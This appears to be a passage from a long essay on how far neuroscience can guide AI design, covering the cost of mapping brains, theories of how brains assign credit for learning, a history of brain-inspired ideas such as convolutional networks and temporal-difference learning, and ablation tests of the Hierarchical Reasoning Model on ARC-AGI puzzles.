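Mammal brains have been mapped only in fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, well under one percent of its brain. The map covers more than 200,000 cells and around 500 million synapses, according to Diario Las Américas. The researchers had also recorded tens of thousands of neurons in the same mouse while it watched images, so they could compare each cell's connections with its activity. Nobody can yet do this for a whole worm. One result, The Transmitter reported, was that the cells that inhibit others coordinate their activity. This reveals something about how the cortex keeps its activity under control, but is still far from explaining how the cortex learns to see.

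The data for a similar piece of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain has more than a million times the volume of that piece. Jain and Lichtman (2026) write that even in the simplest animals, the network is much more complicated than people might have imagined, and that a neuron can have thousands of partners, many of them far away.

### The falling price of a mouse brain

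The maps are getting cheaper very quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain might take 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, producing about 500 petabytes of images at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to check the computer's tracing of each neuron, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

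The Asimov Press essay (2026) puts the job at about five years and 100 million dollars, which is roughly 70 to 200 times cheaper. The author had considered brain emulation absurd when the Wellcome report came out, and credits three advances with the change:

- Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size with a polymer, so that ordinary light microscopes can see what used to require electron microscopes.
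- A nonprofit called E11 Bio has found a way to give each neuron a mixture of proteins that shows up as a distinct colour, which makes neurons easier to tell apart.
- Google's PATHFINDER, an AI program, can check about 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour.

Most of the saving comes from checking, the largest item in the Wellcome budget. At PATHFINDER's quoted speed, one cubic millimetre would still take nearly 15,000 hours, and a mouse brain is several hundred times larger, so a five-year project would have to do much of this work in parallel or speed it up further. The lower cost estimate is also a projection by someone who wants the project to happen. But even if the true cost is ten times higher, a large charity could pay for a mouse connectome, which was previously expected to cost billions of dollars.

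Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but size achieves little by itself. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours to compute. The researchers had to guess the connections between neurons from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show cells, and they gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of the synapses it should have. The Asimov Press author nonetheless thinks a working human emulation could arrive within a few decades.

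### How the brain could work out which synapses to change

An adult connectome shows how a brain is wired at one moment. Someone who wants to build a machine that learns needs to know how the wiring got that way, and this is one of the largest gaps in neuroscience. When a tennis player misses a shot, billions of synapses have contributed to the swing. Some should become stronger, some weaker, and most should stay as they are. Researchers call the problem of working out which synapses should change, and how, credit assignment.

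Artificial neural networks solve it with backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Take a network with one input x, one middle cell h and one output y. A connection of strength w₁ leads from the input to the middle cell and one of strength w₂ from there to the output, so that h = w₁x and y = w₂h. Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and suppose the right output is 3. The training program measures the error as L = ½(y − 3)², and then it does the following:

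1. It runs the network forwards, which gives h = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and y = 2 × 1 = 2.
2. It compares the output with the right answer: 2 − 3 = −1.
3. It multiplies this by h to get the effect of w₂ on the error: −1 × 1 = −1.
4. It passes the error back to the middle cell, multiplying by w₂ on the way: −1 × 2 = −2.
5. It multiplies that by x to get the effect of w₁: −2 × 2 = −4.
6. It moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.05, w₂ becomes 2.05 and w₁ becomes 0.7.

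The output is now 0.7 × 2 × 2.05 = 2.87, much closer to 3. In a bigger network, the program repeats the fourth step layer by layer, so a single backward sweep gives every connection its own correction, even if there are a trillion.

It is hard to see how neurons could do this. To correct w₁, the program needed the value of w₂, which in a brain would be the strength of a different synapse on a different cell. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so the error would need a separate return path whose strengths matched the forward ones and kept matching as they changed. The cells would also have to retain a trace of their earlier activity until the error came back, and keep the error separate from ordinary signals. Learning from sequences is even harder to explain, because an engineer training a network on a sentence typically stores the network's activity at every word and then works through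 the record in reverse, and nobody has found anything in the cortex that stores such a record.

The simplest alternative is for the brain to broadcast one signal to every synapse, such as a burst of dopamine, that indicates whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. Synapses that were active just beforehand then change accordingly. This needs no return path, but one number contains very little information about any particular synapse. If a million synapses vary at once, the effect of each is hard to detect among the others, so the brain would need an enormous number of attempts to learn anything complicated.

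Another possibility is that the return path doesn't have to match. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if the error comes back through fixed random connections. In the example above, suppose the program multiplied by a random number, say 1, instead of w₂ in the fourth step. The correction for w₁ would be based on −2 instead of −4, so it would be too small but in the right direction. If the random number were negative, the correction would at first be in the wrong direction, but w₂ tends to adjust over time until it agrees with the return path. The method works well on simple tasks but has done much worse than backpropagation on difficult ones, such as recognising objects in large collections of photographs.

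In a third family of theories, the cortex forms an expectation before the outcome arrives, and each synapse changes according to the difference between its cell's activity before and after the outcome. The same connections could then carry both the expectation and the correction. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) cites proposals for brain-compatible learning as a reason to bring the two fields together. If the brain has a substitute for backpropagation, it may learn by reducing errors, as artificial networks do.

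The newest theory of this sort is about learning from sequences. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes work by Paul Haider and colleagues, which starts from the idea that cortical neurons can anticipate their own output a moment ahead. By combining what is happening now with what is about to happen, a network of such neurons can learn from a sequence as it unfolds, without replaying it in reverse, and come close to the corrections backpropagation would make. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the cortex couldn't do anything as powerful as backpropagation. But experiments would still have to show that cortical circuits learn this way.

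The experimental evidence so far gives less support to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation itself. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections that backpropagation computes in an artificial network with responses in the human brain. If the brain worked in the same way, the corrections should appear in a particular order and arrangement, starting from the later stages of processing and moving back to the earlier ones. The brain responses matched neither the predicted order nor the predicted arrangement. Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may end up with similar representations of the world but probably learn them by fundamentally different mechanisms.

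That is good evidence against a textbook backward sweep. It is weaker evidence against theories like Haider's, which involve no sweep and so give no reason to expect that order. It also leaves open whether the brain's method is better than backpropagation or just the best that could evolve with cells, which matters to anyone trying to build brain-like AI.

### Predicting the brain without explaining it

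Some laboratories hope to get around the problem by training large neural networks to find patterns in recordings of brain activity, much as LLM developers train theirs on text. They expect the networks' predictions to keep improving with more data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several organisations, including Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink, have released or started building such models this year, and that well-funded teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. The neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in November whether successful predictions would also help to explain the brain, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body.

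There are good reasons to doubt that prediction is enough. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that prediction can't completely replace explanation, and that a neural network trained on brain data poses the same problem as the brain, because it is also a complex system that is hard to understand with the usual tools. The model is still useful, because researchers can run any experiment they like on it. But they could also run any experiment on the chip, and that wasn't enough to explain how it worked.

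A model can also predict brain activity without working like the brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes how researchers at York University in Canada tested vision models that people often call brain-like. They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. The models' internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in primate brains fairly well. But when the team tried to predict the models' activity from the neurons, many of the models' features had no counterpart. Comparisons between two brains did not show this imbalance. The features that did match were also better at predicting how people behave, so the models seem to contain both brain-like features and features unlike the brain's. An engineer who copied such a model to imitate the brain would also copy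 the features that don't match it.

### A decade of predictions

It is hard to judge how fast the gaps will close, but people have made forecasts before. In November 2014, a group of leading neuroscientists published *The Future of the Brain*, a collection of essays about where the field was going. They encouraged readers to check it ten years later. Mineault (2026) checked it in August in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*.

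The plans to collect data succeeded. The Allen Institute in Seattle delivered the atlases it had promised of the brain's cell types, the connections between areas, and how cells respond to what an animal sees. Mineault argues that this worked because a detailed roadmap with a budget and an organisation behind it can generally reach its goals. He also credits the book with naming tools worth having, even where somebody later built them differently.

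The Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro European effort whose most prominent aim was to simulate rodent and human brains, did badly. Its leader, Henry Markram, had told an audience in 2009 that if an earlier project succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years. By 2015 he had lost the leadership after open protests from other scientists, and the project turned partly to building software and databases. It did produce detailed simulations, but reviewers of one recent paper, who called its results solid, thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have given the same results. Matteo Carandini had warned in the 2014 book that including every subcellular detail was "not likely to shed light on the underlying computations."

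Mineault also finds that the field's tools for analysing data have changed little since then, with one obvious exception, so the chip study is more relevant to neuroscience today than its age suggests. The amount of data grew enormously in the same decade, but according to The Transmitter's *Future watch*, neuroscientists have learned a tremendous amount about the brain's parts and still don't know how those parts operate together.

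Given this record, it is fairly reasonable to expect a complete mouse connectome in the 2030s, but not to expect it to come with an explanation of how mice think. But Mineault warns that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially, and he lists the rapid advance of AI in science among the current shocks to the field. The price of the mouse map fell as far as it did partly because an AI program can now do the checking. AI may help with theories next, in which case the last decade is a poor guide to future progress.

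### What a designer would still need

If Byrnes is right, many of the gaps in neuroscientists' knowledge of the brain would not delay someone trying to build AGI. The lecture slides *Integrating Deep Learning and Neuroscience* quote Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind, who argues that in artificial networks "function only weakly relates to structure". He says that knowing what a network was trained to do is more useful for predicting what it computes than knowing its connections. If the cortex is similar, a complete map of an adult's wiring would be a poor guide to building another cortex.

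Designers also lack an account of how the brain handles credit assignment, but for now they can use backpropagation, which works extremely well whether or not the brain does anything similar. They would need the brain's own rule only if it explains why children learn from so little data, or why people can keep learning without overwriting what they already know. The explanation might equally be the brain's training signals, which Adam Marblestone considers more important than its architecture. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how the brain gets so much from so little, Marblestone called it perhaps "the quadrillion-dollar question" and said he didn't claim to know the answer.

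The chip study exposed a lack of explanations at the level between single cells and behaviour, and this gap should worry a designer of brain-like AGI most. The designer can do without the brain's equivalent of every transistor's position, but needs to know that the equivalent of an adder exists and what it is connected to. Neuroscientists have few descriptions of that kind for the cortex, and their standard methods could not produce one for a chip with 3,510 parts.

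A designer has an advantage over someone who only wants to explain the brain, since a guess that makes a program learn better is useful even if it is wrong about the brain. Jonas and Kording thought that guessing might also work for explaining the brain if the brain is simple, because somebody could propose a model, test it, and correct it until it fits. They wrote that this process may never converge if the brain isn't simple. Byrnes is betting that the part a designer needs is simple, but neuroscientists don't yet know whether he is right.

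## Which ideas have passed from brains to AI

Engineers have been taking ideas from the brain since the 1940s, long before anyone could explain how it worked. That record is some evidence about whether the brain can be a useful guide to building AI while it is only partly understood. For each idea, it helps to know what scientists had learned about the brain, what engineers took from it and changed, and whether they would probably have come up with the idea without it.

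### Neurons as switches

By 1943 physiologists knew that a neuron either sends a full pulse or sends nothing, and that some inputs encourage it to fire while others hold it back. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts turned this into a mathematical model. As long as no inhibitory input is active, their neuron follows the rule

y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ, and otherwise y = 0

Here each x is 1 if that input is firing and 0 if it isn't, and θ is a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, the neuron fires only if both inputs are firing, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". An inhibitory input lets a neuron compute "not", and a network of these neurons can compute any combination of the three.

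McCulloch and Pitts's model leaves out most of what neurons do. Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that it was "complete rubbish". One of his examples is a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the further the body stretches, which a unit that is only on or off can't represent. Part of the idea also came from computing, since Alan Turing's work on the principles of computation inspired McCulloch and Pitts, according to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*.

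Their networks didn't learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections in the brain grow stronger with use, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine whose connections had adjustable weights. As The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* points out, modern AI still depends on the idea that the connections are the part that changes. But Rosenblatt did not use Hebb's rule. If x is an input, y the unit's output and t the right answer, the two rules are roughly

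Hebb: Δw = η · x · y

Rosenblatt: Δw = η · (t − y) · x

Under Hebb's rule, a unit that fires when it shouldn't strengthens the very connections that misled it. Rosenblatt's rule weakens them.

Engineers probably didn't need the brain for that correction. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a very similar rule, derived from the mathematics of electronic filters. It is essentially the same as the error rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed for animals twelve years later. But Widrow and Hoff called their device an adaptive neuron, so they knew something about brains. It is harder to think of a likely source other than the brain for the broader plan of building a learning machine from many simple connected units.

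### From a cat's visual cortex to image recognition

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place. Others, which they called complex, responded to the same angle anywhere in a wider area, as if each collected signals from several simple cells.

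The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980. His network alternated layers that detected patterns with layers that tolerated small shifts in position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten digits. Its descendants came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s. Networks of this type are called convolutional networks, and their built-in bias towards local patterns came up in the argument about innate structure.

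The engineers made one very useful change by having all the detectors in each set within a convolutional network detect the same pattern, each in a different place. Suppose 576 detectors each cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. If each detector had its own weights, the network would have to learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 numbers, but sharing one set of weights reduces this to 25.

Real cells differ from one another. In their 1959 paper, Hubel and Wiesel described cells that responded to areas of different shapes, from 4 to 10 degrees across, and some that worked with only one eye. So the copying that made the design practical contradicts the data that inspired it. Engineers also had a good reason, unrelated to cats' brains, to use copies: an object looks much the same in either corner of a photograph.

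Convolutional networks are still the best case for neuroscience among the examples here. Fukushima credited biological research from two decades earlier for his design, and its alternating layers of detection and pooling follow the cat's visual system fairly closely. Engineers might have arrived at the design anyway, but probably later. It has also turned out not to be necessary, because since 2020 transformers with much less built-in knowledge of how images are laid out have matched convolutional networks when trained on enough images.

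### Replaying memories

In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal place cells that were active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again while it slept. One influential theory holds that the hippocampus records experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and would otherwise overwrite old knowledge with new.

In 2013, DeepMind, now part of Google, used something similar in a program that learned to play Atari games. At each step the program stored what was on the screen, what it did, how the score changed and what it saw next. It trained on a random handful of these steps, not only on the latest one. Random sampling helps because successive moments in a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on one long stretch can forget how to handle the others.

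In Asterisk, Marblestone calls DeepMind's program partly a digital echo of hippocampal replay, and perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning by 1992, before Wilson and McNaughton's result, and for an engineering reason. A robot's experiences are hard to collect, so using each one only once is wasteful. Rats tend to replay events in sequence, sometimes backwards, whereas the program shuffled them.

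Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to take up Lin's method, which is a smaller contribution than inventing it. Ideas have since moved from AI to neuroscience as well. In 2015 DeepMind improved its program by replaying surprising steps more often. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw used a related principle, that the brain replays whatever would most improve its future choices, to explain which memories rats replay.

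### Two ideas that owe the brain little

Almost all of today's leading AI systems are transformers trained with backpropagation, and neither idea came from a discovery about the brain.

An interest in the mind helped to produce backpropagation, an efficient way of applying the chain rule from calculus, but no finding about neurons suggested it. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general procedure in 1970 to study how rounding errors build up in a calculation. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and many of the people who worked on neural networks in the 1980s did so to understand the mind. Whether the brain does anything similar to backpropagation remains an open question.

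The transformer came out of work on machine translation. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, which lost details of long sentences. Researchers added a step called attention, in which the network compares the word it is working on with the words in the original sentence and draws mostly on the relevant ones. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer, a network made almost entirely of attention steps. It could process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips.

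Transformers use a mechanism called "attention", a term from psychology, but its likeness to the way people concentrate on some things and ignore others is too loose to explain the design. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues more generally that digital computers allow a far richer range of mathematical operations than biological networks do. An engineer who used only the operations neurons can perform would give up some of the computer's advantages. Even Anthony Zador, who thinks AI owes a great deal to neuroscience, described transformers as almost a counter-example in a podcast interview published by The Transmitter (2024).

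Physics has been another source of ideas. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, traces the forerunners of deep learning back to John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, which treats neurons rather like tiny magnets. He adds that the transformer is closely related to a modified Hopfield network. Researchers noticed this after the transformer was already in use, so it doesn't show where the design came from. The influence of physics is clearer in diffusion models, which generate most AI images and were inspired by thermodynamics.

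### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The most impressive exchange between the fields began with animal psychology. The Rescorla–Wagner error rule treats each trial as a single event, so it can make wrong predictions when one signal comes before another. Suppose a dog has learned that a tone means food, and a trainer then turns on a light before the tone and gives no food. The dog usually comes to respond to the light as well, at least for a while. But the rule predicts that the light will acquire a negative value, because the tone leads the dog to expect food (a value of 1) and none arrives (a value of 0).

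Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved this in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning. The learner doesn't wait for the final outcome. It treats any change in its own prediction as news, and learns from that:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The error δ is the reward just received, r, plus the next prediction multiplied by γ, minus the current prediction. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α is the speed of learning.

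Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a tone follows a second later, and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives a second after that. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let the values of the light and the tone both start at 0. On the first trial, the tone produces no error, because 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone already predicts juice, so its arrival produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the light begins to gain value.

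| Trial | Error when the tone arrives | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light afterwards | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

After many trials the tone and the juice no longer surprise the learner, but the light still does, because the learner can't predict when it will appear. Just before the light, the learner expects roughly no reward, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

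Wolfram Schultz, a neuroscientist then in Switzerland, had found this pattern in recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys, but he had no formula for it. At first the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, they went quiet at about the time it was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, who knew the work on temporal-difference learning, recognised the pattern as its error term, and in 1997 they and Schultz published the explanation.

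The neuroscience of dopamine can't have inspired temporal-difference learning, since the explanation of dopamine came a decade later. Animal psychology did influence the algorithm, but may not have supplied the method itself. Sutton and Barto published models of animal learning in 1981 and 1990, and only the second contained temporal-difference learning. Both models used largely the same experiments, but Sutton and Barto's understanding of the mathematical problem had changed in between. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 had already used a related technique, adjusting its score for a position towards the score it gave to positions later in the game. Engineers might well have developed the method without studying animals, although Sutton and Barto were thinking about animals when they worked it out.

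### Later trouble, and later successes, for the dopamine theory

In the basic theory, every dopamine neuron signals the same error. In 2017 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind got better results on Atari games with a program that learned the whole range of rewards it might receive instead of only the average. Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) then looked for something similar in mice.

If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a cell that gives equal weight to good and bad surprises will settle on a prediction of 5. A cell that gives good surprises three times the weight will settle on the prediction V where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5, and one that does the opposite will settle on 2.5. A reward of 5 would then be worse than the second cell predicted and better than the third predicted. Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in this way, and that together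 they contained enough information to reconstruct roughly which rewards the mice had been getting. Adam Lowet and colleagues (2025) found that cells in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, encode how variable a reward is. When they destroyed the dopamine inputs, the information about variability became disorganised but the information about the average survived.

Dopamine neurons also seem to discount future rewards at different rates, as Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) reported in mice. These differences let an animal distinguish a small reward now from a bigger one later. For a neuron with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step is worth about the same as a reward of 1.37 three steps after that, because 1.37 × 0.9³ is about 1. For a neuron with γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth only 1.37 × 0.5³, or about 0.17.

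These findings extend the theory, but a rival account would replace it. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues (2022) proposed that dopamine helps animals to learn causes by looking backwards from an important event to find which earlier events come before it more often than chance would explain. In one experiment, they gave mice sugar water at random times with no signal. The dopamine response grew as the mice gained experience, whereas the simplest form of temporal-difference learning implies that it should start out large, because each reward is a surprise, and then stay the same or shrink.

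Defenders of the older theory have a good reply. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between trials. When the rewards came without warning, the mice and their dopamine both responded less to the original signal, but when another signal announced the rewards, both responses stayed the same. The causal-learning model did not fit these results, while a temporal-difference model did, provided that it represented the wait between trials properly. That condition matters because researchers can make a theory fit many results after the fact if they can adjust its assumptions about what the animal is keeping track of. The dispute is unresolved, but the textbook version of the theory is certainly too simple.

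Engineers can use temporal-difference learning without settling the dispute, because it works in machines even if dopamine does something else. But if the brain doesn't use the method, the case is a much weaker argument for copying the brain.

### Will neuroscience drive AI again?

Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind, made the best-known case that neuroscience will contribute to AI. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which he wrote with three colleagues, argues that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms. It can also support existing ones, because finding an algorithm in the brain is a sign that it could be part of a general intelligence. The second use is easier to defend from the historical record. For example, dopamine research gave engineers another reason to take temporal-difference learning seriously, although the method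 did not come from that research.

Zador and a group of prominent neuroscientists and AI researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, went further in a white paper first released in 2022, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. It calls neuroscience an "essential driver" of AI and asks for more investment in basic research. The group also proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to cope with the world as skilfully as the real one. They reason that language and games are recent or unusually human abilities, while evolution has spent more than 500 million years on the skills that all animals share.

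Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the usual reply. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power, mainly search and learning, work best in the long run. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs. This helped at first, but simpler programs with more computing power later outperformed theirs.

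This is a strong argument against writing down what an adult brain knows, but a much weaker one against borrowing how a brain learns, which is itself a general method. Sutton co-invented an algorithm that came partly from thinking about animals. Byrnes's proposal that the cortex learns from scratch fits the lesson quite well. Marblestone's fits it less well, because if a machine needs hundreds of specific training signals that evolution worked out one at a time, somebody has to put them in by hand.

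Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in an online discussion of the white paper. He said that insights from neuroscience had been getting less important to AI, and that DeepMind had talked about them less, probably because its main results hadn't depended on them. When another participant pointed out that the 27 people behind the paper were eminent, Christiano answered that 27 people can hold a view while it loses support. He also cited a survey of language-processing researchers from around that time, in which about 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any problem. He would have guessed under 5% before 2018. But 60% of the respondents still expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the field's top five results in 2030.

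The cases above mostly support Christiano about the trend. The ideas that most clearly came from neuroscience rest on findings from the 1940s to the 1960s. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), by the neuroscientist Renato Duarte, reaches a similar result by analysing citations. Duarte finds that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly gets tools in return. He thinks the actual machinery of recent AI owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience. According to a commentary in The Transmitter responding to this analysis, citations may understate the influence because people carried ideas between the fields. Rumelhart and Hassabis are good examples of how that could happen.

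People who have worked in both fields also describe a separation. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also has a post at Stanford. He describes how the two fields have diverged and where they might still meet. Brain Inspired's *BI 193 Kim Stachenfeld*, a conversation with a DeepMind neuroscientist about the company's original and current vision, opens with the remark that neuroscience-inspired AI is not really what is going on any more. The AI researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou, in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, thinks neuroscience can suggest what to attempt, but mathematics and engineering usually have to supply the method. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, even recommends that neuroscientists check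 which principles of generative AI also operate in the brain.

Brains may still hold useful ideas for AI despite the declining trend. Christiano accepted that far more detailed measurements of brains could produce a different kind of insight. Ganguli thinks the most promising places to look are where brains still do much better than AI. For instance, people choose their own experiences and learn from carefully ordered lessons, while a language model starts with text that someone else selected. He also suggests that the brain may learn efficiently because its main parts use different learning rules, unlike a transformer, which is much the same throughout. These guesses are specific enough for engineers to try.

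### What the cases leave out

People remember the brain-inspired ideas that worked. Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to build AI on a theory of the cortex, and its early systems never displaced deep learning. Hinton spent years on "capsules", groups of artificial neurons partly inspired by the small columns of cells in the cortex, and few people use them today. Many other attempts presumably ended as unpublished programs that didn't work. The list of famous successes therefore can't show how good a guide the brain is, because it leaves out the number of attempts. Three successes would make the brain an excellent guide if engineers had tried ten of its ideas, but a poor one if they had tried a thousand.

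Nobody has counted how often ideas from the brain succeed in AI, or how often ideas from elsewhere do. A fair comparison would need both rates, since most ideas from mathematics and physics fail too.

Inventors' own accounts aren't fully reliable either. Calling a method brain-inspired can attract attention and money, and people can easily mistake a likeness they noticed afterwards for the origin of the idea, as may have happened with replay. Inventors can also overlook a real influence, since an engineer who studied psychology years ago might use an idea from it without remembering the source.

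Independent discoveries, such as Lin's and Samuel's, are the best evidence that an idea didn't depend on the brain, but we can't tell from them how long everyone else would have taken to find it. We also can't know how AI would have developed in the 1980s without Hubel and Wiesel's work. None of these cases involved copying the brain's whole learning system, which brain-like AGI would require. Engineers took one part at a time and combined it with whatever else worked, so a part that is useless in a conventional network might still matter in a more brain-like one, or vice versa.

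## Controlled tests of brain-inspired AI systems

In an ablation, an engineer replaces the brain-inspired part of a finished program with an ordinary one, retrains the program and compares the scores. This is fairly close to an experiment nobody can run, such as repeating the 1980s without Hubel and Wiesel's work to see what image recognition would have lost.

New AI systems usually differ from their rivals in several ways at once, so the fair test of a mechanism borrowed from the brain is to replace it with an ordinary one and keep everything else the same. Suppose a program with a module modelled on the hippocampus scores 60% where an older program scored 40%, but its builders also trained it for longer and on cleaner data. If it still scores 58% with an ordinary module and the same training, the hippocampus-like module accounts for about 2 of the 20 points.

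The ordinary part should have as many adjustable weights, use as much computation and get as much tuning as the brain-inspired part it replaces. Engineers also need to repeat the test, because chance strongly affects the results. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained one puzzle-solving program twice, changing only the random starting point. The two runs scored 70.0% and 84.6% on the same test, a bigger gap than many published improvements.

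### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that parts of the brain work at different speeds. Activity in areas close to the senses changes from moment to moment, while higher areas combine information over longer periods and guide the faster ones.

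HRM imitates this with two small transformers, a fast one and a slow one:

L ← f(L, H, x)

H ← g(H, L)

Here x is the puzzle, L is the fast network's working state and H is the slow network's. In the inner loop used in the published experiments, the program updates L twice and H once, does the same again, and then reads its answer from H. In the outer loop, it keeps both states and repeats the whole sequence, up to 16 times. During training it compares its answer with the right one after every pass and adjusts its weights. It also learns when to stop.

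Wang and colleagues give brain-based reasons for nearly all of this. They link the corrections after each pass to rhythms that regulate when the brain learns, and the stopping rule to the difference between quick and deliberate thinking. They also send each correction back through only the last two of the inner loop's six steps. Ordinary training would send it through all six, which requires a record of every step, and they doubt that the brain keeps one.

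"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" tested its model, HRM, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three grids before and after some change, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With 27 million parameters, HRM scored 40.3% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, and 21.0% for an ordinary transformer of HRM's size. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, while the language models tested solved none.

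The paper compares HRM with a mouse, too. A measure called the participation ratio estimates how many independent directions a group of cells uses:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in two directions, PR = (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, PR is close to 1. In the mouse cortex, PR is about 2.25 times as high in higher areas as in lower ones. In the trained HRM, PR was 90 in the slow state and 30 in the fast state, about three times as high. An untrained copy showed no such difference.

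Wang and colleagues admit that this evidence is correlational. The likeness could also arise simply because the slow state holds the answer, and answers differ from puzzle to puzzle. The comparison doesn't show that the likeness helped HRM solve anything.

### Which part of HRM did the work

After HRM's announcement got millions of views on social media, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, analyzed the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. HRM scored 32% on 100 of these from ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 a puzzle, and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from 40% on ARC-AGI-1 was fairly large but didn't suggest cheating, and the foundation called the result impressive for such a small model.

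The team then ran an ablation, replacing HRM's fast and slow networks with a plain transformer that had the same number of parameters and leaving the rest of the training system unchanged. The untuned transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, and the two did equally well when limited to one pass through the outer loop. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the 5-point gap.

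The outer loop mattered far more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight roughly doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one when it answered still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

The ordinary transformer that scored 21% lacked both the brain-inspired networks and the outer loop, so its lower score can't be attributed to the missing networks alone. When ARC Prize added the loop to the transformer, most of HRM's advantage disappeared.

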